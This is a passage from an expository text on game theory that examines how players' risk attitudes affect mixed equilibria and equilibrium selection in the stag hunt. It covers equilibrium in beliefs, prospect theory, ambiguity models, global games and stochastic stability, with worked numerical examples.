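Fiat and Papadimitriou use mean minus variance as their main example, but it is not quite strictly convex, because the extra term in the variance of a mixture is zero when the two lotteries have the same mean. In the earlier version of the stag hunt with a bonus of 1.5, both actions have the same mean and variance at a belief of 0.6, so a player who subtracts variance accepts any mixture of them. Both players hunting stag with probability 0.6 is therefore a mixed equilibrium, even though all four payoffs are different. But means and variances are rarely both equal at the same belief, so the conclusion that almost all games lack mixed equilibria still holds for this valuation.

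Determining whether a particular game has an equilibrium is also hard. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that this problem is NP-complete for two players who use mean minus variance, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. The players can either agree on such values, which is an equilibrium, or fall back on a copy of Crawford's game, which has none.

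Experiments do not show that people's preferences are quasi-concave. Crawford describes a 1976 study by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang, who asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Forty-five percent of the rankings were inconsistent with linearity. Of these, 59 percent favored the mixture and 41 percent disfavored it. Three later experiments found a roughly equal split.

The economist Jerry Green showed that people who strictly prefer a mixture to each of its parts can be led through a series of gambles to a dominated result. He took this as a reason to require quasi-convexity, under which a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. But Nash's theorem needs quasi-concavity, under which a mixture is never worth less than the worse of its parts. A valuation has both properties only if mixing equally good lotteries never changes their value, as under expected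 utility and some more general theories.

### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's remedy is to let players be less uncertain about their own actions than their opponents are. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player's belief about the other is a probability distribution over the other's best replies, but the other player may know which one they will choose.

In the game above, Row believes that Column will play left with probability 0.586, and Column believes that Row will play up with probability 2/3. Given these beliefs, both actions are best replies for each player, so neither belief assigns any probability to a mistake. A risk-neutral Row would be indifferent at q = 2/3, so Row's risk aversion changes the equilibrium belief about Column. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, two players who use r(p) = p² each expect the other to hunt stag with probability 0.72, instead of 0.6.

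Every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if valuations are continuous. To prove this, Crawford replaces the players with imaginary ones who accept any mixture of options they find equally good. Nash's theorem applies to these players, and their equilibrium probabilities serve as beliefs for the original ones. When preferences are quasi-concave, equilibrium in beliefs coincides with Nash equilibrium.

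The drawback is that the theory no longer predicts what anyone does. Under the theory, Column assigns probability two thirds to Row playing up, but Row may play up every time. If Column learned from experience that Row always did so, Column would abandon that belief. The beliefs must also be common knowledge, and the theory does not explain how players arrive at them.

### Treating a player's own randomising differently

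Another remedy is to count only the opponent's randomness as risk. Metzger and Rieger value each of a player's actions separately, then average those values, weighted by the probabilities in the player's own mixture. If up and down are both worth 0.343 to Row, so is every mixture of them. Under this rule, every finite game has an equilibrium if valuations are continuous.

In 1991 the economists Eddie Dekel, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal studied players who care about the order in which uncertainty resolves. If Row's coin lands before Column's action becomes known, Row can replace each of its own actions with its certainty equivalent before evaluating the coin toss. At q = 0.586 both certainty equivalents are 0.343, so Row accepts the toss. If Column's action becomes known first, Row evaluates the toss separately for left and for right, and an even mixture is worth only 0.29.

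When valuations are convex, a player who evaluates the coin first in this way has the same equilibrium probabilities as under Metzger and Rieger's rule and under equilibrium in beliefs. In the example, these are 2/3 for up and 0.586 for left. The three approaches differ in what the probabilities mean and in what they require of the players. The last two require Row to treat a risk from Row's own coin differently from an equal risk created by Column, although both lead to the same final distribution of money. A player who cares only about that distribution would treat the two risks the same.

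### Prospect theory and dominated actions

Metzger and Rieger developed their model for players who follow prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give too much weight to small probabilities. The original version transforms each probability separately and can predict that people will choose a dominated lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, avoids this by weighting outcomes by rank, separately for gains and losses.

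In games the advantage appears to reverse. Under the original theory, a player gives the same weight to each of the opponent's actions whichever action the player is considering. An action that pays more in every case therefore always scores higher. Under the cumulative theory, the weights depend on how each action's payoffs rank. Metzger and Rieger give an example with a reference point of 7 and an opponent who is equally likely to play left or right:

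| Action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Bottom | 6 | 7 | 4.6 |

The player chooses top, although bottom always pays more. Both of top's payoffs are losses, so their weights add up to 1. Bottom has one loss and one outcome that counts as a gain, each with a weight of 0.354, so its weights add up to only 0.708.

This result depends on the unusual assumption that the reference payoff of 7 has a value of 7. In prospect theory the reference point normally has a value of zero, as it does in Tversky and Kahneman's own formula. With values of x − 7, top scores −2 and bottom scores −0.35, so the player correctly chooses bottom. In general, missing weight doesn't affect an action's score when it would have applied to a value of zero, and cumulative prospect theory then never favours an action that another pure action dominates.

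A second example does not depend on this assumption. One action pays 3 if the opponent plays left, another pays 3 if the opponent plays right, and both pay nothing otherwise. A safe action always pays 1. Tossing a coin between the first two actions pays 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does. With a reference point of zero, linear values and strong probability weighting, a player who thinks left and right equally likely values the coin toss at 0.6 and takes the safe 1. A player who follows the original theory with linear values would never do this. But the coin toss can leave the player with nothing, so preferring a sure 1 is less clearly a mistake than choosing 5 over a guaranteed 6 or 7.

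The reference point can also prevent an equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2, and the reference point is 1 if there is any chance of taking the 1, and 2 otherwise. The player enjoys getting 2 only when it feels like a gain, so they want the probability of taking the 1 to be as small as possible but not zero. There is no smallest positive probability, so the player has no best strategy. Metzger and Rieger's existence proof therefore requires the reference point to change smoothly.

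### Players who distrust their probabilities

In Choquet expected utility, the weights on an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1. A hunter might give a weight of 0.5 to the other hunting stag and 0.3 to the other hunting hare. The remaining 0.2 goes to each action's worse outcome. Stag is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and hare is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.3.

The economist Rothe uses this theory for players who are not sure that their opponents are rational. With probability 1 − ε the opponent is rational and plays the equilibrium strategy. With probability ε the opponent might do anything, and the player prepares for the worst. In a Choquet–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy σ maximises

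(1 − ε)u(σ, σ*) + ε min u(σ, τ),

where σ* is the rational opponent's strategy and the minimum is over every strategy τ that an irrational opponent could use. A tail average is a maximum of linear functions, but this expression contains a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave in the player's own probabilities. An equilibrium therefore exists for every ε.

These players can strictly prefer to randomise, because it protects them against the worst case. Treat the stag hunt payoffs as utilities. A hunter who chooses stag with probability 0.2 averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if the other hunts stag and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the other hunts hare. No other strategy guarantees as much. This leads to the following equilibria:

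- Both hunting stag is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 0.4.
- Both hunting hare is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 0.6.
- Above 0.6, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag with probability 0.2.

As doubt about the other player's rationality grows, the stag equilibrium therefore disappears before the hare equilibrium. The thresholds rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that the player treats an irrational opponent as completely unpredictable, which Rothe defends by arguing that there is no theory or stable regularity for predicting how such people play. The second is that the opponent cannot react to the result of the coin toss, since otherwise randomising would not protect the player.

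### Games with payoffs estimated from data

*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) studies players who know the payoffs only from a sample of past cases. It averages a player's payoff in each case over everyone's randomising, then applies a coherent valuation, such as the tail average, to the distribution of these averages across cases. Loizou had earlier used the tail average in the same way. A player's average payoff in each case is linear in the player's own probabilities, and a coherent valuation rewards diversification, so the player's valuation is concave in those probabilities and an equilibrium exists.

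In the coordination game, two players each choose one of two actions. Both get 1 if their choices match in state A or differ in state B, and nothing otherwise. State A has probability 0.6, and neither player knows the state. Each player scores a distribution of payoffs by its mean minus γ times the average shortfall below the mean.

If the players match, they get 1 with probability 0.6 and the average shortfall is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so matching is worth 0.6 − 0.24γ. If one player tosses a fair coin, the average payoff is 0.5 in both states, so there is no shortfall and the toss is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.2, matching is worth 0.552 and both ways of matching are equilibria. With γ = 0.8, matching is worth only 0.408 and the pure equilibria disappear. The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.42, above which at least one player tosses a fair coin in every equilibrium.

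The coin toss removes the risk in the model, but a player who tosses the coin once still gets 1 or nothing with even odds. Matching gives a 60 percent chance of 1, so its distribution of actual payoffs first-order dominates that of the coin toss. Gangwani and Sinha's model therefore suits players who face the same unknown state many times, so that their randomising averages out, better than players who choose once. The model also leaves out the main risk in the stag hunt, which is what the other hunter will do. When the payoffs are known, its players are risk-neutral about that choice, and their threshold belief stays at 0.6.

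The approach can still help with estimation error. Gangwani and Sinha tested it in a prisoner's dilemma with uncertain payoffs, where the players computed their equilibrium from only five samples. Over 100 repetitions, a larger penalty for shortfalls tended to raise the players' average payoff on new data, though not steadily, and the worst payoffs became worse.

### Which valuations treat unrelated games separately

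*Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements on predictions instead of choosing a valuation first. Its main axiom, narrow bracketing, requires that if people play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs, combining a prediction for each game gives a valid prediction for the pair. The paper also assumes that if one action's payoff distribution first-order dominates another's, players choose the first action at least as often as the second.

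These axioms lead to statistic response equilibria. Players score each action with one of the additive valuations that Mu and colleagues identified. The players then either choose an action with the highest score or choose noisily, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), where a larger λ means less noise. If expected utility is also required, the only scores left are CARA certainty equivalents. If instead predictions must not depend on the units of payoff, the scores left are mixtures of the mean, the worst payoff and the best payoff, with noisy choice.

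In the stag hunt with λ = 2, risk-neutral players have a noisy equilibrium in which each hunts stag about 98 percent of the time. With the entropic measure at β = −1 and the same noise, the only equilibrium left has each player hunting stag about 0.3 percent of the time. Without noise, both hunting stag would be an equilibrium for either kind of player. A small chance that the other hunts hare eliminates this equilibrium for the risk-averse pair, because each player's caution makes the other less likely to hunt stag.

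Sandomirskiy and colleagues also prove that one further requirement forces players to be risk-neutral. The requirement is that behaviour must not change when a player's payoffs change by an amount that does not depend on the player's own action, such as the bonus for both actions when the other hunter chooses hare. This is close to the best-reply invariance that Harsanyi and Selten required of risk dominance. But such a bonus can change a risk-averse player's threshold belief, as it did in the earlier examples. A theory that treats unrelated games separately and respects first-order dominance therefore cannot have both this invariance and a role for attitudes to risk.

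## Selecting an equilibrium in a game played once

The stag hunt has the same two equilibria whatever the hunters' attitudes to risk, but those attitudes change how confident a hunter must be that the other will help before choosing stag. Theories of equilibrium selection combine this threshold with an assumption about the hunters' beliefs to predict what they will choose.

### How a valuation moves the threshold

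Square-root utility raises the threshold belief for hunting stag from 0.6 to about 0.75, so the share of possible beliefs that support stag falls from 40 to about 25 percent. Other valuations move the threshold by different amounts.

| Valuation | Threshold belief | Share of beliefs that support stag |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with u(x) = x² | 0.43 | 57% |
| Mean | 0.60 | 40% |
| Mean, worst and best (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.625 | 38% |
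| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | 0.72 | 28% |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | 0.75 | 25% |
| Tail average, worst 40 percent | 0.80 | 20% |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Maximin | 1 | Certainty only |

Attitudes to risk matter only at intermediate beliefs. At a belief of 0.9, every valuation in the table except maximin favours stag, and at 0.4 they all favour hare.

Hunters may get information that changes their beliefs about each other before they choose. In *Playing It Safe*, a later version of their paper on safer actions, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) prove that this information can't reverse the effect of risk aversion. Since hare is safer than stag, a more risk-averse hunter chooses hare at least as often on average as a less risk-averse one, whatever the source or quality of the information.

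### When risk aversion changes the selection

Since risk dominance tests each action at a belief of one half, a change of utility function changes the selection if it moves the threshold across one half. Pease and Whitmeyer give an example, with payoffs in money:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 16 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 7 | 8 |

Against an opponent equally likely to play either action, A has an average payoff of 8 and B has 7.5, so A is risk-dominant for risk-neutral players. With square-root utility, A's expected utility is 2 and B's is 2.74, so B is risk-dominant. A is now the better choice only if the opponent plays A with probability above 0.68, up from 0.47 under risk neutrality.

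The selection changes here even if only one player is risk-averse. Harsanyi and Selten's rule multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone, and the players can have different utility functions. If one player is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility, the products are 9 × 1.35 ≈ 12 for the A equilibrium and 8 × 2.83 ≈ 23 for the B equilibrium, so B is risk-dominant.

Greater risk aversion cannot overturn the selection if the risk-dominant equilibrium's action is the safer one. To prove this, measure payoffs in the players' original utility. When the other player takes the safer action, taking it too raises a player's utility from g₀ to g₁. When the other player takes the alternative, switching to the alternative raises it from l₀ to l₁. Risk dominance requires

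g₁ − g₀ ≥ l₁ − l₀,

and the conditions for being safer are g₀ ≤ l₀ and g₁ ≤ l₁. A more risk-averse player applies an increasing concave function φ to these utilities. Since φ flattens as utility rises, its average slope from g₀ to g₁ is at least its average slope from l₀ to l₁. The interval from g₀ to g₁ is also at least as long, so

φ(g₁) − φ(g₀) ≥ φ(l₁) − φ(l₀),

and the same equilibrium is still risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, hare's gain runs from 0 to 3 and stag's from 2 to 4, so no amount of risk aversion makes stag risk-dominant. A taste for risk can do so, as the threshold of 0.43 with u(x) = x² shows.

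When risk dominance and payoff dominance conflict, the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant has the higher payoffs, so l₁ > g₁. Risk dominance then requires l₀ > g₀, which makes the risk-dominant action the safer one. More risk aversion therefore never resolves the conflict in favour of the higher-payoff equilibrium, but it can create a conflict where none existed. In the example, both criteria select A when players are risk-neutral, but risk aversion makes B risk-dominant.

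In other games, caution can still make players more likely to choose the public-spirited action. In Pease and Whitmeyer's whistleblowing game, everyone benefits if at least one person reports wrongdoing, but anyone who reports bears a loss. Suppose two colleagues each get 4 if anyone reports and nothing otherwise, and each loses 1 by reporting. Reporting is safer because a reporter is sure of 3, while a silent colleague gets either 4 or nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each colleague reports with probability 0.75 if they are risk-neutral and 0.87 if they have square-root utility, so the chance that nobody reports falls from about 6 percent to about 2 percent.

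### Global games

The definition of risk dominance uses a belief of one half but gives no reason for players to hold it. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived the criterion from a global game, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes them with a small private error.

Suppose the village pays a bounty θ to anyone who hunts stag, whether or not the hunt succeeds. A negative θ is a fee, and the original stag hunt has θ = 0. Hunting stag then yields 4 + θ or θ, while hunting hare still yields 2 or 3. If both hunters know θ exactly and it lies between −2 and 3, both equilibria exist.

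Now suppose each hunter sees only a signal, equal to θ plus a private error of at most 0.1. The two errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Before seeing their signals, the hunters consider all bounties in a wide range equally likely. Risk-neutral hunters can then reason as follows:

1. A hunter with a signal above 3 expects a bounty above 3 and hunts stag whatever the other does. A hunter with a signal below −2 hunts hare whatever the other does.
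2. A hunter with a signal of exactly 3 thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other hunts stag with probability at least one half. Stag is worth at least 3 + 2 = 5 and hare at most 2.5. This hunter hunts stag, and so does one with a slightly lower signal.
3. The same argument applies at each new cutoff k. Stag is worth at least k + 2 and hare at most 2.5, so the cutoff keeps falling until it reaches 0.5.
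4. From the other end, a hunter whose signal equals the cutoff for hare expects the other to hunt hare with probability at least one half. Stag is worth at most k + 2 and hare at least 2.5, so this cutoff keeps rising until it too reaches 0.5.

The only rule that survives is to hunt stag if the signal is above 0.5 and hare if it is below. With no bounty, both signals lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so both hunters choose hare. Hare is also risk-dominant exactly when the bounty is below 0.5. A hunter at the cutoff believes the other will hunt stag with probability one half, because the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than their own.

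Van Damme and Carlsson proved that the players must conform to risk dominance in two-player, two-action games as the errors shrink to zero. Oyama's *Global Games* (2024) sets out a version for more players and actions, in which each signal is the true state plus an error multiplied by a scale factor. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare trace a large literature on applications of the method to Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks.

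If the payoffs are money and the hunters are risk-averse, every comparison in the argument uses expected utility instead of the mean. With square-root utility and very small errors, the cutoff k solves

½√(4 + k) + ½√k = ½√2 + ½√3,

which gives k ≈ 0.88. (The function also needs some increasing extension for negative payoffs, but its shape there does not affect the cutoff.) For bounties between 0.5 and 0.88, risk-neutral hunters would go after stag and these hunters would go after hare. Global games therefore select the equilibrium that is risk-dominant in utility. Pease and Whitmeyer's result shows when more risk aversion would leave that selection unchanged, and they conjecture that the selection would extend to players who are also unsure about each other's attitudes to risk.

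The argument works only if the hunters can reason through many rounds of elimination. With errors of at most 0.1, their signals differ by at most 0.2, so each round moves a cutoff by less than 0.2. To rule out stag in the original game, the lower cutoff must rise from −2 to 0, which takes more than ten rounds. With errors of at most 0.01, it takes more than a hundred. The errors must also be private. If the village announced the exact bounty to both hunters, neither would have to guess what the other had seen, and both equilibria would exist again.

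### Optimists and pessimists

Doubts about the other hunter's behaviour can remove an equilibrium even when both hunters know the payoffs. Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, study players who use the mixture of mean, worst and best payoffs that Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant proposed, which can be written as

V = (1 − δ) × mean + δ[w × worst + (1 − w) × best].

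Here δ measures how little players trust their own beliefs, and w measures their pessimism. These players give weight to the worst and best payoffs even when they expect the other player to do something else. The earlier threshold formula for the stag hunt becomes

0.6 + δ(3w − 1)/(5(1 − δ)).

If this exceeds 1, even a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag chooses hare, so the stag equilibrium disappears. If it is below 0, the hare equilibrium disappears.

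| Distrust δ | Pessimist (w = 1) | Balanced (w = ½) | Optimist (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | Only hare | Only hare | Only stag |

Caution about the other player's choice would not have this effect on its own. In *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, Beggs (2021) studies players who can be risk-averse about the other's choice but not about their own randomising, and shows that their pure equilibria are the usual ones. In Eichberger and Kelsey's model, an equilibrium disappears because players also take into account actions they do not expect.

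Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, prove a more general result for games in which higher actions by others make a player both better off and more willing to choose a higher action. Enough distrust leaves a single equilibrium. Sufficiently optimistic players choose higher actions than in the highest original equilibrium, and sufficiently pessimistic players choose lower actions than in the lowest. The stag hunt here does not quite fit, because a hare hunter does worse when the other hunts stag. This helps explain why even balanced hunters end up with only the hare equilibrium.

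The model of peace-making in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007) fits better. Two sides each choose how much effort to make, from 0 to 1. Each side gets a benefit of 1 if both make full effort, and otherwise a small multiple of the square of their total effort. If that multiple is 0.1 and full effort costs 0.6, there are two pure equilibria, one with full effort and one with none. With these numbers, only full effort remains an equilibrium if both sides give the best outcome an extra weight above 0.625. Only zero effort remains one if they give the worst outcome an extra weight above 0.375, so it takes less pessimism to rule out peace than optimism to secure it.

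An analyst needs estimates of δ and w to apply the model. Eichberger and Kelsey take them from an experiment by Michael Kilka and Martin Weber on choices in financial markets, where both averaged about 0.5. With those values, the stag hunt has a threshold of about 0.7, and both equilibria remain.

The same values do select an equilibrium in some other games. Suppose two players choose effort levels, and each receives the lower of the two levels minus c times their own. Any common level is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if c is between 0 and 1. Raising effort above the common level brings a gain only in the best case, which has weight δ(1 − w) = 0.25, so only the highest level survives if c is below 0.25. Lowering effort brings a loss except in the worst case, so the loss has weight 1 − δw = 0.75, and only the lowest level survives if c is above 0.75. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles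 Holt, effort costs moved people's choices in the same direction. Risk dominance gives a similar answer without extra parameters, since with two effort levels, high effort is the better choice when the other player's probability of choosing it is above c.

The freedom to adjust δ also makes the theory harder to test. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, Eichberger and Kelsey find that there are still two equilibria at the estimated values. Selecting the better one with slightly less optimism than average requires δ above 5/7 (about 0.71), but the highest estimate was 0.61. They suggest that people may trust their beliefs less in games with several equilibria. This is plausible, but the financial data can't confirm it.

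### Payoff dominance and promises

Payoff dominance does not depend on the hunters' attitudes to risk, because every increasing utility function ranks 4 above 3. The argument for it is that both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium and both know this, so they would choose it if they could decide together. Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players could rely on this reasoning without meeting.

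Almost everyone would choose the better equilibrium in Hi-lo, which seems to support them. But that equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so the example doesn't show which criterion should prevail when the two conflict. Payoff dominance also takes no account of what happens to a hunter whose partner fails to help, as the bet with a stranger showed.

Talking before the hunt might make each hunter more confident of the other's help. Robert Aumann objected that a promise to hunt stag is uninformative in his version of the game. Even a hare hunter gains if the other hunts stag, so everyone will promise stag whatever they plan to do. Charness (2000) set out to test this objection in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

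How much a promise is worth depends on how often hare hunters make it. Suppose a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to be planning stag or hare. Those planning stag always promise it, and those planning hare make the same promise with probability q. After a promise, the probability that the other will hunt stag is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q) = 1/(1 + q).

In Aumann's game q is 1, so the belief stays at 0.5. In this stag hunt, a false promise lowers a hare hunter's payoff by 1 if the other hunter believes it, so q should be low. A risk-neutral hunter will act on a promise if q is below 2/3, but a hunter with square-root utility will do so only if q is below about 1/3. Hare hunters must therefore be more honest for a more risk-averse listener to act on a promise.

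*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an earlier account of Charness's experiment, notes that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found experimental support for Aumann's view that agreements are fragile when players care which action the other takes.

### What a threshold leaves open

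A threshold predicts a hunter's choice only when combined with an assumption about the hunter's beliefs. A hunter with square-root utility needs a belief above 0.75 that the other will choose stag in order to choose it too, but the utility function doesn't determine whether the hunter has that belief. Risk dominance assumes a belief of one half and selects hare, while payoff dominance in effect assumes that each hunter is confident of the other and selects stag. Both selections are the same for risk-neutral hunters and for those with square-root utility, so the assumption about beliefs matters more here than the difference between these two attitudes to risk.

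Even if we measure both hunters' beliefs and utility functions accurately, the choices we predict from them may not form an equilibrium. If each hunter believes the other will choose stag with probability 0.7, both choose stag if they are risk-neutral and both choose hare if they have square-root utility. But if both are risk-neutral and one puts the probability at 0.7 while the other puts it at 0.5, the first chooses stag, the second chooses hare, and the first catches nothing. Each has made the best choice given their belief, and in a game played once neither can choose again.

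## Selecting an equilibrium in a population that keeps adjusting

Hunters in a village who meet day after day can see what others usually do and adjust their choices. They end up all hunting stag or all hunting hare, depending on how they started. Evolutionary game theorists add occasional mistakes to this process and work out which of these outcomes the population then spends most of its time in. Unlike the theories for a single game, this approach needs no assumptions about what inexperienced players believe.

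### Counting mistakes

Suppose a village has 100 hunters, who are paired at random for each hunt. From time to time one hunter, picked at random, reconsiders. The hunter treats the share of the village now hunting stag as the probability that the next partner will hunt stag, and chooses the best reply. A risk-neutral hunter therefore chooses stag if the share is above 0.6. With a small probability ε, the hunter takes the other action by mistake.

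Without mistakes, a village with more than 60 stag hunters moves to all stag, one with fewer than 60 moves to all hare, and each stays there unless hunters make mistakes. Starting from all hare, 60 hunters must switch to stag by mistake before stag is as good as hare, while starting from all stag, only 40 must switch to hare. Each mistake multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by about ε, so the probability of leaving all hare is of order ε⁶⁰ and the probability of leaving all stag is of order ε⁴⁰. When ε is small, the village is therefore far more likely to leave all stag than all hare, and it spends almost all its time hunting hare.

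An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the idea to work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 1990. For a village of ten hunters, the time with everyone hunting stag, divided by the time with everyone hunting hare, is exactly

(ε/(1 − ε))².

This is 1/81 when hunters err 10 percent of the time and about 1/9,800 when they err 1 percent of the time. The exponent is 2, the difference between the six mistakes needed to leave hare and the four needed to leave stag. With 100 hunters, the exponent is 20.

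Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same selection with players who each see only part of the record of past play and reply to that part. Players in these models need not believe that a partner is equally likely to take either action. The test at one half arises instead because leaving hare takes more mistakes than leaving stag exactly when the threshold is above one half.

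### Adding attitudes to risk

Mohammadi and colleagues replace the mean in this process with the entropic measure, and assume that everyone in the population has the same β. If a share x of the village hunts stag, the two actions score equally when

xe^(4β) + (1 − x) = xe^(2β) + (1 − x)e^(3β).

Solving for x gives the threshold

x* = (e^(3β) − 1) / [(e^(3β) − 1) + (e^(4β) − e^(2β))].

This is the risk-neutral formula with e^(βz) in place of each payoff z. At β = 0 it becomes 0/0, but its limit as β approaches 0 is 0.6. The table gives the threshold for several values of β and the number of mistakes needed for a village of 100 to leave each equilibrium.

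| β | Share of stag hunters needed | Mistakes to leave hare | Mistakes to leave stag | Long-run equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.89 | 90 | 11 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | Hare |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 48 | 53 | Stag |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 43 | 58 | Stag |
| 1 | 0.29 | 29 | 72 | Stag |

The village switches from hare to stag where the threshold equals one half, which requires e^(3β) − 1 = e^(4β) − e^(2β). Writing y for e^β turns this into

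y⁴ − y³ − y² + 1 = (y − 1)(y³ − y − 1) = 0.

The root y = 1 is not a solution, because it corresponds to β = 0, where the threshold is 0.6. The other factor gives y³ = y + 1, so y ≈ 1.325 and β ≈ 0.28. A hunter with this β values a coin toss between 4 and nothing at about 2.5, more than its mean of 2. The village therefore settles on stag only if its hunters are clearly fond of risk, and on hare if they are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

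Mohammadi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-action game of this kind has exactly one such switching point if one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin. As β rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, the share needed for the payoff-dominant action falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it equals one half at exactly one value of β. The population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium when β is above that value and on the maximin equilibrium when β is below it.

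The theorem holds for each β once the population is large enough, but the required size can grow without limit as β approaches the switching point. For example, with β = 0.35 and 11 hunters, leaving either equilibrium takes six mistakes, so counting mistakes doesn't select between them. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reviews other results in which selection depends on the number of players.

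### When costly mistakes are rarer

So far, a hunter makes a mistake with the same probability however much it lowers the score. Under logit choice, the noisy rule used earlier in statistic response equilibria, a mistake that lowers the score by D has a probability of roughly e^(−D/η), where η measures the noise. How hard it is to leave an equilibrium then depends on the total loss in score from the mistakes along the way, not on the number of mistakes.

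For risk-neutral hunters, this makes no difference to the selection. The first hunter to leave hare loses 3, and the loss falls to zero as the share of stag hunters rises to 0.6. Leaving hare therefore takes 60 mistakes with an average loss of 1.5, for a total loss of about 90. Leaving stag takes 40 mistakes with an average loss of 1, for a total of about 40. In a large population, this comparison amounts to selecting the action with the higher average score over all shares of stag hunters from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

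With the entropic measure, the same algebra applied to this average gives y³ = y + 2, so the switching point is β ≈ 0.42, which differs from the one found by counting mistakes. A village with β = 0.35 therefore settles on stag if all mistakes are equally likely and on hare under logit choice. However fond of risk, a hunter who is certain of meeting a hare hunter loses 3 by choosing stag, while one who is certain of meeting a stag hunter loses only 2 by choosing hare. Logit choice depends on the sizes of these losses, so hare keeps an advantage until the threshold has fallen to about 0.45.

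Mohammadi and colleagues prove that logit choice also gives a single switching point in all the games covered by the previous theorem. An analyst who doesn't know which of these two rules people follow can therefore predict the direction in which β moves the selection, but not the value of β at which it changes.

Other patterns of error can even reverse the direction. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a 1996 proof by the economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman that suitable error rates can make any stable state of the mistake-free process the long-run outcome. Suppose risk-neutral hunters err with probability ε when hare is the best reply but only ε² when stag is. Leaving stag still takes 40 mistakes, but their combined probability is now of order ε⁸⁰, compared with ε⁶⁰ for leaving hare, so the village settles on stag. The reliability of a prediction from stochastic stability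 therefore depends on its account of why people err.

### Equilibria that every attitude to risk selects

Changing β has no effect on the selection if the same equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case. Such an equilibrium is called super-dominant. (One of the two comparisons may be a tie.) Mohammadi and colleagues give this example:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
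| **Play A** | 4 | 1 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 2 |

A player who chooses A gets 4 if the opponent also plays A and 1 otherwise. A player who chooses B gets 2 if the opponent also plays B and 0 otherwise. Against a population split evenly between the actions, each action's two payoffs are equally likely, and the lottery from A first-order dominates the lottery from B. The share of A-players needed to make A the best reply is therefore below one half at every β. It is 0.19 at β = −1, 0.20 at β = 0 and 0.08 at β = 1.

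The proof compares the gains from matching the other player's action. Matching a partner who plays A raises the payoff from 0 to 4, and matching one who plays B raises it from 1 to 2. The interval from 1 to 2 lies inside the one from 0 to 4, so any increasing function of payoffs rises more over the wider interval.

This argument is not enough under logit choice, where the sizes of the losses also matter. Mohammadi and colleagues compare each share z of A-players with the opposite share, 1 − z. They show that A's advantage at the higher of the two shares always exceeds any disadvantage at the lower one. A therefore scores higher on average over all shares, so the population settles on A whatever its β.

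Kandori and colleagues had already found one case of this kind. If both actions have the same worst payoff, their risk-neutral players end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. That equilibrium is super-dominant, so risk-averse and risk-seeking players end up there too.

### Losses and reference points

The stag hunt has no super-dominant equilibrium, but hare is both risk-dominant and maximin. Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Prospect dynamics and loss dominance*, call an action with both properties loss-dominant. Their players compare payoffs with a reference point and count losses more heavily than gains. With such players, risk dominance alone no longer ensures that an equilibrium is stochastically stable, but loss dominance does, for any degree of loss aversion and any reference point.

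*Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2019) shows that this result comes from concave utility, not from loss aversion in particular. An action stays risk-dominant under every concave utility function exactly when it is risk-dominant and maximin in the original payoffs. Sawa and Wu's utility functions are concave because they consist of two straight segments, with the steeper one for losses. For convex functions, which describe risk-seeking players, the corresponding condition is risk dominance together with payoff dominance.

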